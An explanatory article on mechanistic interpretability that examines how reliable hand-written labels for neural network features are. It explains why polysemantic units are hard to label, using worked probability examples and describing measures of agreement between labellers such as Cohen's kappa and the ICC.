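# How reliable hand-written labels for neural network features are, and why polysemantic units are harder to label

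## What a feature label is and how people write one by hand

A feature label is a short description, in ordinary language, of what one part of a neural network responds to or does, such as "plural nouns" or "say a capital". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs, write these labels because training produces numbers without names. The usual method is to find the inputs on which a part of the network is most active, read them and describe what they have in common. The label depends on which inputs the labeller saw and on the labeller's judgement, so another person, or the same person with other examples, might have written something else. A label is reliable to the extent that different labellers and examples lead to the same description. Even a label that everyone agrees on might be false of the network, in which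 case it is not valid.

### Neurons, directions and sparse features

Neural networks process an input in layers of neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces a number called its activation, which is higher when the neuron responds more strongly. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has a separate activation at every token.

Many neurons are hard to label, although they are the obvious candidates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from a browser to a web server) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a neuron that responds to only one is called monosemantic.

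A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Like a neuron, it has an activation on every input, which is the sum of the neurons' activations, each multiplied by its weight. Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic suspected that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions, which is called superposition. To find those directions, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few active directions out of many.

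Let $x$ be the list of activations at one point in the network. In the notation of Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, the encoder computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_d h + b_d.$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. Each entry of $h$ is the activation of one sparse feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most of $h$ at zero. To keep $h$ sparse, Bricken and colleagues use a penalty on the size of the activations, whereas Singh and colleagues keep only the 32 or 100 largest entries and set the rest to zero. $h$ is usually much longer than $x$. The autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues examine most closely has 4,096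 sparse features for a layer of 512 neurons. The one in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which works on patches of images, turns 768 numbers into 8,192.

This training produces directions without reference to concepts, so a person still has to work out what, if anything, each one represents. The procedure is the same for a neuron, a direction and a sparse feature, and the word "unit" covers all of them.

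### A labelling session

To label a sparse feature such as the one Bricken and colleagues number A/1/3450, a labeller runs a large collection of text through the model and records the feature's activation at every token. The labeller then sorts the results by activation, strongest first, and reads the first 10 or 20 top-activating examples. Each is a snippet of text with shading on the tokens where the feature is active. For an image model, the display would mark regions of a picture.

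This unit responds to text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Someone who saw only Arabic snippets might label it "Arabic language". That label doesn't fit the Farsi and Urdu snippets, but all three languages share a writing system, so the label becomes "Arabic script".

Next the labeller looks at examples that activate the feature less strongly. To allow this, Anthropic's display in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) includes examples at several levels between the maximum and zero. For A/1/3450, other kinds of text mix in as the activation falls. A labeller can respond by widening the label, adding a note, or judging that the weak activations matter less. Bricken and colleagues lean towards the last of these, reasoning that large activations have larger effects on the model's predictions.

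Researchers can also check a label against the unit's effect on the model's output, by estimating from the network's weights which next tokens the unit makes more or less likely when it is active. A/1/3450 most strongly promotes Arabic characters and the fragments of computer code that represent them. The autoencoder wasn't trained on the model's outputs, so this match adds evidence beyond the examples.

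Hand-written labels are usually very short. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 sparse features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand for a project on language-model circuits. The labels average 2.98 words, and only 235 of them are distinct. "Plural nouns" alone appears on 101 features. Seventy features also carry a note from the annotator, and in more than half of these notes the annotator hedges, as in "mainly in PPs, object position. not sure if spurious" (a PP is a prepositional phrase). Some of the repetition arises because the collection has many features from the same area of grammar, so the figures are weak evidence about sparse features in general. Even if all 101 "plural nouns" labels are true, they don't tell a reader how those features differ, and anyone who copies a label without its note leaves out the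 annotator's doubt.

### Choices that change what the labeller sees

Researchers have not settled on how many examples to use or how to choose them. Singh and colleagues use ten per unit, reasoning that the single strongest example may be untypical of what activates the unit, while a long list brings in weak and noisy cases. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, take the ten strongest and five more sampled in proportion to activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, take twenty. The last two groups collected their examples for automatic measurements, but a person labelling by hand faces the same decisions.

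The dataset matters as much as the number. Tian and colleagues search 2 million tokens of text, while Arora and colleagues search the first 128 tokens of each of 1,000 web documents, at most 128,000 tokens in total. A unit for a rare concept may hardly activate in a sample that small. The mix of texts can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues draw on public collections of documents and chat conversations, and they could not always tell whether a unit responded only to a narrow set of inputs or whether those inputs were common in their data.

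The length of the snippet also matters. Tian and colleagues show ten tokens on either side of the active one. After this cut, many of their units no longer fired on their own examples, and the team dropped any unit that failed to fire on more than a tenth of its shortened snippets. Arora and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's activation they could trace to the eight tokens before it in the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Those tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a short snippet may leave out the words that made the unit active, and the labeller has no way of noticing.

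People need more context than a single token to label a feature in a music model. In the models that Singh and colleagues study, one token covers about 20 milliseconds of sound, which is too short to recognise anything in, so they rank whole clips, most of them about ten seconds long, by the unit's average activation. They calculate that even if only 1% of the 65,536 sparse features in one autoencoder were in use, listening to ten clips for each would take about 18.2 hours, not counting time to think about the labels. By McCann's count, language-model autoencoders now have between a hundred thousand and ten million features, so researchers leave most labelling to machines.

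### The two claims in a label

To call A/1/3450 an "Arabic script" unit is to claim that when the unit is active, Arabic script is usually present, and also that when Arabic script is present, the unit is usually active. Bricken and colleagues call these properties specificity and sensitivity:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{unit active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{unit active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

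Statisticians would call the first quantity precision and use "specificity" for something else. Measuring either quantity requires a way to recognise the concept without relying on the unit. This is easy for Arabic script, because its characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the training data and 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That second share is 25% where the unit is barely active and 98% where its activation exceeds 5.

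The unit's sensitivity is weaker. In a random sample of text, the unit did not activate on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different sparse feature for Arabic script activated instead. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the unit's activation and the independent score for Arabic script was 0.74. Bricken and colleagues chose this unit partly because such a score was simple to build, and they note that building one for a concept like fantasy games would be hard.

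A labeller who reads only the top examples tests neither claim fully. Those examples come from the upper end of the activation spectrum, where specificity is highest, so the labeller doesn't see the region where three quarters of the tokens don't fit the label. The top examples also can't test sensitivity, because they exclude inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive.

Tian and colleagues looked for such missing inputs. They gave a language model the activating examples of a sparse feature, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not explain the failures, because human raters who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that had failed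 to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, against 83% of the texts that did activate it. The 82 features are a modest share of those that scored well, about 6%, but the rate could be quite different among the roughly four fifths of the original sample that the researchers had already set aside as too rare or too dependent on long context.

### Hand labels in attribution graphs

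Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in March 2025, use hand-written labels. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at one particular next token. Its nodes include the units active on the prompt, and its arrows show how strongly one node raises or lowers another. The units come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers. After the researchers remove the nodes with little influence on the answer, hundreds often remain, joined by tens of thousands of arrows. Until someone labels the units, the graph shows how they affect each other but not what they represent.

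People interpret and name units one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable, though they base this on experience and give no figure. Two kinds of unit were easiest to label. Units that respond to particular words are common in early layers, and units that promote particular words are common in late layers and were given names of the form "say X". Units in the middle layers took more work. For these, the labeller may also consult the unit's connections to other units in the graph, which a list of top examples does not show.

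The researchers then group units that play the same role on the prompt. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of a name containing "Digital", three units respond to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the answer, so the researchers combine the three into one "supernode". They also group polysemantic units by their role on the prompt. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, they grouped one unit with the Jordan-related units even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

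*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers read the examples for each important unit and sorted the units into groups that they named "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In their diagram, arrows run from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" towards "say Austin". They concluded that the model first works out the state and then its capital, but also uses a shortcut that skips the middle step. This conclusion depends on the name "Texas" being right. To test it, they suppressed the "Dallas" group, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" activations with those of a "California" group, it answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and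 groups before these experiments, so the results could not influence the names. However, the tests act on whole groups, and a group may behave as expected even if some of its members have the wrong label.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) set out to automate the annotation of attribution graphs in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They say that fully annotating one graph by hand can take one to two researcher-hours.

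Ameisen and colleagues tested their hand-written labels on addition. Sums of two numbers below 100 allow only 10,000 possible prompts, so they could chart a unit's activation on every one and compare the chart with the label they had written from examples of ordinary text. They found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labeled one unit as representing sums ending in 5, based on what came next in the text, but it responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Few other subjects allow such a complete check, and the researchers expect their labels for vaguer concepts, such as the many gradations of refusal, to be worse.

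They nevertheless report that imperfect labels let them find significant structure in the graphs, and Lindsey and colleagues describe their own labels as "very rough interpretations". In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) take the same view of machine-written labels. Their monitor uses sparse features to predict whether an AI agent needs to call an external tool and how risky the call would be. A language model labels a few of the most important features based on their top-activating examples. Tatsat and Shater describe the resulting phrases, such as "password creation, security management", as "brief interpretability anchors" and warn against reading them as definitive names.

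## Why a unit with one dominant meaning is easier to label than a mixed one

The precision of a hand-written label depends partly on the unit. If all the top-activating examples show one concept, the labeller can simply name it, although a label that is easy to write is not always more accurate. When the examples show several concepts, the labeller has to decide which ones count, and someone else may decide differently.

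### How concepts come to share a unit

The standard explanation is superposition, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still gives it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. Their artificial inputs are lists of concept strengths, $x$. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, $h = Wx$, and training adjusts it to recover the original:

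$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

When $h$ has only two numbers for five concepts, how many concepts the network represents depends on how often they occur. If they are present in every input, the network represents the two most important in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If five equally important concepts are each present in only 5% of inputs, the network represents them all, in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

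Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one concept is present at strength 1 and all the directions have length 1, the readings along the five directions are 1 for that concept, about 0.31 for each of its neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. The ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, and a negative bias $b$ can remove the small positive ones. The remaining confusion arises when two concepts occur together, and any particular pair does so in only 0.25% of inputs. In a network without the ReLU, the harm from interference always outweighs the benefit of storing extra concepts, so the network never stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

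Each number in $h$ is a weighted sum of several concepts' strengths. In another version, Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to $h$, which makes its entries behave like neurons. With ten concepts and five neurons, the same network could contain some neurons with a weight for one concept and others with weights for several. Neurons became more polysemantic as the concepts became rarer.

The experiments also suggest why the concepts in a polysemantic neuron are often unrelated. Concepts that never occur together interfere least, and the toy networks tended to store those in overlapping directions. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, which fits this account because a passage is rarely in two languages. Still, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their toy networks' behaviour carries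 over to real networks.

A unit can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to rule out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still hard to interpret. They explain the result with an example in which a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. The loss is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. *Polysemanticity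 or Polysemy?* (2026) also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks that had enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

Some units only look polysemantic. The same paper warns that the inputs that suggest several concepts may all contain one written word with several senses, such as "bank". Other units may track a single quantity that the labeller wouldn't think of. A network can multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2]$, and a neuron that computes $x+y$ will respond when either number is large. A unit that tracked entropy would become more active when a gas warmed up and also when two gases mixed, which might look like two concepts to someone who had never studied thermodynamics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a network's concepts need not have a natural human description. Such units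 may have one accurate label that the labeller doesn't know.

### A worked example

The toy networks suggest a simple model, in which a unit's activation is the sum of the strengths of the concepts in the input, each multiplied by a weight. Take a dataset of 1,000,000 inputs. Concept A occurs in 100 of them and concept B in 1,000. Where a concept occurs, its strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If A and B occur independently, the expected number of inputs that contain both is 0.1, so the example ignores them. The unit computes

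$$u = 1.0 \cdot A + 0.5 \cdot B.$$

No B input can produce an activation above 5, but about half of the A inputs, roughly 50, do. The top 20 examples are therefore all A, with activations from about 8 to 10. The chance that fewer than 20 A inputs exceed 5 is below one in a billion. Anyone who recognises A will therefore label the unit "A", even when working from a fresh dataset of the same kind.

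Yet about 91% of the inputs that activate the unit (1,000 of 1,100) are B. The label "A" has perfect sensitivity, because every A input activates the unit, but its specificity is only 9%. Bricken and colleagues suggest that weak activations matter less. If each input counts in proportion to its activation, the A inputs total about 500 and the B inputs about 2,500, so B still accounts for 83%. The label "A" describes most of what the unit does only if strong activations matter out of proportion to their size.

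A longer list of examples can still miss a second meaning. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for separating the concepts in units of image models, notes that a longer list covers a wider range of activations and may capture more concepts. Here, going from 20 examples to 40 adds only more A inputs, because B appears only after the first 50 or so. Nearly all the examples after that are B, because B inputs outnumber A inputs by 20 to 1 below an activation of 5, so a list of 100 would be about half B. The labeller could learn as much from ten examples by dividing the range from 0 to 10 into ten equal bands and drawing one example from each. The upper five would be A and the lower five would usually all be B.

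Checking the label on random inputs may not expose the mistake either. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical unit that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. If a random sample includes neither, the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score for predicting that the unit stays inactive. The unit in the worked example is active on 0.11% of inputs, so a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no active input.

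Now set both weights to 1, so that the unit computes $A + B$. Both concepts can reach 10, and they appear among the strongest activations in proportion to their frequency, about 1 to 10. The top 20 contain two A examples on average. The chance that A is missing altogether is

$$\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{20} \approx 15\%.$$

There is a further 30% chance of exactly one A, which a labeller could easily dismiss as noise. With only ten examples, A is missing 39% of the time. If two people each take their top 20 from a different dataset of the same kind, there is about a 25% chance that only one of them sees A. They may then write different labels even if they would have judged the same examples identically.

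A monosemantic unit that computes only $1.0 \cdot A$ completes the comparison:

| Unit | Top 20 examples | Likely label | Activating inputs that fit the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A + 0.5B$ | All A | "A" | 9% |
| $A + B$ | About 2 A and 18 B | "B", or "A and B" | 91%, or 100% |
| $A$ | All A | "A" | 100% |

A dominant concept makes labels more reliable without making them more valid. Labellers agree about $A + 0.5B$, but their label doesn't fit most of the inputs that activate it. They may disagree about $A + B$, but even those who overlook A write a label that fits 91% of the inputs that activate it. Because $A + 0.5B$ and the monosemantic unit have the same top 20 examples, a person who reads only those can't tell the two units apart and has no reason to be less confident about $A + 0.5B$.

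### How far real units resemble the example

Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their top examples but respond to other concepts at lower activations. Labels based on the top examples can therefore miss the weaker concepts. The researchers searched the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons in their model and found Arabic script in only one example. A person who labelled every neuron this way would probably never write "Arabic script", although the sparse autoencoder found a direction for it in the same layer.

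Their sparse feature for DNA sequences is much closer to being monosemantic. They compared it with a simple rule that looks for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. At lower activations the feature and the rule often disagreed, but in all but two of the cases they examined, the feature was responding to DNA that the rule had missed, for instance because of a space in the sequence. The label "DNA" therefore remains reliable at lower activations.

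Most sparse features are probably less clean than that. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would give other concepts small weights and make the unit look inconsistent at low activations. A threshold can remove some of these weak responses. Suppose A and B are each spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a unit computes $\text{ReLU}(A + 0.1B - 1)$. B alone never activates the unit, and the unit misses only the weakest tenth of the A inputs. If B's weight were 0.5, the threshold would have to be 5, and the unit would miss half of the A inputs.

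The clean break at 5 in the worked example depends on the assumption of uniform strengths. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) found that a unit's activations for one concept tend to follow a bell curve, and that the overlap between the curves for different concepts ranges from almost none to complete. If the curves overlap, a few strong B inputs will reach the top examples and give the labeller a hint of the second meaning. If they are far apart, the size of a mixed unit's activation can still show which concept is present, as in the example, where an activation above 5 means A and one below 5 nearly always means B.

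Fereidouni and colleagues scored this separation from 0 to 1. For four news topics, the units of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B averaged 0.37, while the sparse features of one autoencoder trained on it averaged 0.65. They also compared the sets of the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech, which overlapped by about 38% in the model and 18% in the autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders therefore reduce sharing but do not eliminate it. The separation score is only a rough guide to polysemanticity, because a unit that responds to commas would be active in news on every topic but still have one meaning.

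### Dominant concepts and dominant directions

Researchers also call a direction dominant if it accounts for much of the variation in a network's activations, but such a direction can lack a dominant concept. The standard way to find these directions is principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible at right angles to the earlier ones.

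One reason is that a concept's share of a unit's variance depends on how often the concept occurs as well as how strongly it activates the unit. In the unit $A + 0.5B$, concept A fills the strongest activations, but B accounts for about 71% of the variance because it occurs more often.

Principal components can also merge concepts. When Elhage and colleagues gave a toy network two correlated concepts, $a$ and $b$, and room for only one direction, the network stored their first principal component, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. If the concepts were fur and ears, "animal" might be a good label, but a labeller would have more trouble with inputs in which only one was present. Principal components are also always at right angles to each other. In superposition there are more concepts than dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be at right angles, and the components cannot line up with every concept.

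The direction that explains the most variance in a language model's activations may not represent anything in the text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined the middle layers of ten models and found that this direction, the first principal component, carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. A few extremely large activations caused this. Models use them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw attention largely regardless of their meaning. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first position of each text reduced the component's share from 97% to 3%, so a labeller who studied this direction would mostly have been looking at where texts begin.

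This also affects which sparse features people choose to label. Many combinations of directions can add up to the first principal component, and common training methods don't favour any particular one. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A person who labelled the most important features first would mostly be describing features that another training run would not have produced.

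Those features were also hard to describe in some models. Delisle and Tan had one language model label the 100 most important features of Pythia-1.4B and another use the labels to predict when each feature was active. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the labels scored 0.55 or 0.67, depending on which model wrote them. When Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training the autoencoder, the scores rose to 0.73 and 0.74. The same change lowered the scores in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, so not every model has this problem.

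Zhang and Wang studied a related kind of dominance, the average share of an autoencoder's total activation that a sparse feature supplies. They sampled more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. A language model wrote a label for each feature, and a judge model used the label to rank three inputs by activation, a task that random guessing gets right one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features with the largest shares, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The gap is small and was not statistically significant in two of the seven autoencoder designs, but it does not support the idea that the most prominent features have the cleanest meanings. A coherent set of top examples would not prove that a feature has a clean meaning either, because people can find patterns even in the top examples for random directions.

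### Feature splitting

Making an autoencoder larger often divides one sparse feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "mathematics" feature that splits into "algebra", "geometry" and others. Bricken and colleagues observed this with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

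When a feature splits into several, its label tends to stay true but become too broad. The middle-sized autoencoder has three features that fit the label "base64", but one responds more to letters and another to digits. The researchers could see no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that it responded especially to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then found that it responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. A labeller would have had to decode the top examples to see this.

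Some features split into narrower ones that are still easy to label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one sparse feature for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a lowercase l. Whether one broad feature or two narrow ones are better depends on what the labels are for.

Other splits hide what the features have in common. In an autoencoder for the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found one feature that responds to "the" and another that responds to possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together, yet their directions were similar. Adding either direction to the model's internal state raised the score of the same next token by a similar amount. The labels "the" and "possessives" would describe when the features are active, but not their similar effect on the model's output.

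Such cases make it risky to assume that each concept has one unit. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares learned units in Gemma 2 2B with sememes, basic elements of word meaning. Close one-to-one matches were rare, and recovering a sememe usually took several units together.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a sparse feature for a general concept stays inactive in certain cases because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin and colleagues discovered this in 2024 while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words. One sparse feature looked like a good detector of tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity into a number from 0 to 1, was 0.81. But it did not respond to "short", which activated a separate feature for that word.

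The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction contained a small "starts with S" component, about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But on the word "short", the "short" feature was about five times as active as the main feature usually is, so its total contribution was similar. Switching it off greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect.

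Absorption happens because autoencoders are trained to keep few features active. Every "short" token starts with S, so an autoencoder with one feature for each concept has to activate both features on that token. Suppose "starts with S" has strength 3, "short" has strength 4 and their directions are perpendicular. If the penalty is the sum of the activations, it is 3 + 4 = 7 for two separate features. A single feature pointing in the combined direction needs an activation of only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and the reconstruction is just as good. Jin and colleagues prove that this holds in general, and that autoencoders with a fixed number of active features also benefit, because the combined feature takes up one place instead of two.

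Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with artificial data. They trained an autoencoder on four concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one of the rare concepts occur only alongside the common one. The feature for the common concept stopped responding whenever that rare concept was present, and the feature for the rare concept pointed in the combined direction of the two concepts.

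They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place. However, they tested only first letters, and spelling forms an unusually strict hierarchy, so the rate for vaguer concepts could be different. Jin and colleagues have since reduced both splitting and absorption with an extra training penalty, but the penalty is guaranteed to work only under a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

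An accurate label for the S feature would be roughly "starts with S, except 'short' and some other words". A labeller is unlikely to write that, because every example shown starts with S. The label "short" is also incomplete, because it omits the spelling information that its feature contributes. In the unit $A + 0.5B$, the inputs that contradict the label still activate the unit, so a labeller who reads far enough down the activation range will find them. The exceptions that absorption creates have an activation of zero, so they don't appear at any level.

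## How the reliability of a label is measured

How often two labellers agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If they agree on a share $p$ of units and write incompatible labels for the rest, at most one of them is right about each disputed unit, so their average accuracy cannot exceed $(1+p)/2$. With 60% agreement, the limit is 80%. Agreement sets no lower limit, because people who see the same misleading examples tend to make the same mistake.

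Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a neuron in a chest X-ray model that is labeled "lung opacity" but actually responds to one hospital's markings. If all the top examples came from that hospital and showed cloudy lungs, a panel of radiologists might agree unanimously on the wrong label. They use "stability" for whether a unit gets the same label on different datasets, which is close to reliability, and "faithfulness" for whether the label captures what the unit responds to, which is close to validity.

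Researchers measure reliability by repeating the labelling with a different labeller, dataset or procedure and comparing the results. The right comparison depends on whether the results are categories, texts or numbers.

### Agreement on categories

Suppose two people each judge 100 units as clear or unclear, with these results:

| | Second person: clear | Second person: unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
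| First person: clear | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First person: unclear | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 units, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But each of them calls 80% of the units clear, so they would often agree even if they judged at random. The probability that both would say "clear" by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the probability that both would say "unclear" is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 0.68 in total. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

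$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 units, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.62.

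Kappa also depends on the mix of units. Suppose the two people disagreed on 20 of 100 units, and each called 10 of those 20 clear. If they had agreed on 40 clear and 40 unclear units, their raw agreement would still be 0.80, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. If they had instead agreed on 80 clear units and no unclear ones, kappa would be −0.11. A study of mostly clear units can therefore report a low kappa even when the raters rarely disagree, so it helps to publish the full table of counts.

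In this example, kappa measures only whether the two people agree that a unit is clear. They could both call it clear and then name different concepts.

### Comparing labels in free text

People who describe a unit in their own words rarely choose the same words. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) asked three people to describe each of about 20,000 neurons in image models. The descriptions of one neuron were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". These labels share no words, but all three could describe the same pictures. The extent of the disagreement is hard to judge because snakes, chains and poles are all long and thin, yet someone who relied on "brown snakes" would not expect the neuron to respond to a chain.

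Researchers often use a language model to measure how similar two labels are. One approach turns each label into a vector and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Another, BERTScore, takes context into account as it matches each token in one label with the most similar token in the other, then averages the similarities.

Both measures compare wording and meaning, so they can miss differences in the inputs that the labels pick out. "The word before a comma" and "the word after a comma" are almost identical, but they usually refer to different words. A similar problem arises when researchers compare the meanings of units. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) gives the example of stripes on a zebra and stripes on a boarfish. The two are similar in meaning, but a model that has to tell the animals apart may treat them very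 differently.

BERTScore values are also hard to interpret, because they depend on the language model used to compute them and on whether researchers rescale them. In the study by Hernandez and colleagues, labels that different people wrote for the same neuron had average BERTScores between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports averages between 0.83 and 0.92 for machine-written labels of the same sparse feature. This difference does not show that machines agree more than people. A better reference point would be the similarity between labels for different units chosen at random, calculated in the same way.

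Similar labels do not always get similar scores. Van der Ben and colleagues had a language model label each sparse feature five times, each time from a different random draw of strongly activating examples. For one feature, the five labels were nearly identical, with an average BERTScore of 0.944. But when another model used those labels to predict the feature's activations, the correlation between predicted and actual values ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers attribute the variation to the test texts.

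Some studies also measure validity by text similarity, comparing a label with a human-written reference label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, consider this unreliable because it assumes that each neuron has one correct description. A polysemantic neuron may have several partial descriptions, and a neuron that responds to a particular graphical pattern may have no good description in words.

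A more direct way to compare two labels is to apply both to the same inputs and record which inputs fit each label. The results are categories (fits or does not fit), so kappa can measure the agreement. This takes more work because someone has to judge every input against both labels, and the sample has to include inputs on which the labels might differ.

Researchers can also avoid free text by choosing labels from a fixed list, as several automatic methods for image models do. To measure how stable such labels are, Yan and colleagues create 100 new datasets by drawing inputs at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. They label the unit on each dataset and count how often each label appears. They then collect the most common labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, which gives a short list of candidates. Their guarantee that this list is likely to include the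 right label holds only if that label is among the options and fits clearly better than the rest. Because all 100 datasets come from the same inputs, the method can't show whether the labels would stay the same on a different kind of data.

### Reliability of scores

Some studies give each unit a number, such as a rating of its clarity from 1 to 5 or a score for how well its label predicts its activations. To check whether such scores are reliable, researchers measure each unit several times and calculate the intraclass correlation (ICC):

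$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-unit variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$, comes from stable differences between units, and the within-unit variance, $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$, comes from changes in the same unit's score between measurements. If these are 0.04 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.8, so 80% of the variance comes from stable differences between units.

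Van der Ben and colleagues follow a common convention in which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good and anything higher is excellent. These thresholds are only a guide, because the ICC, like kappa, depends on which units a study includes. If the researchers in the example dropped all the units with low scores, the between-unit variance might fall to 0.01, which would reduce the ICC to 0.5 even though the measurements would be no noisier.

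The ICC can also be stricter than an ordinary correlation. If one rater always scores units a point lower than another, their ratings are perfectly correlated, but the difference lowers the ICC in versions that measure whether the scores themselves match.

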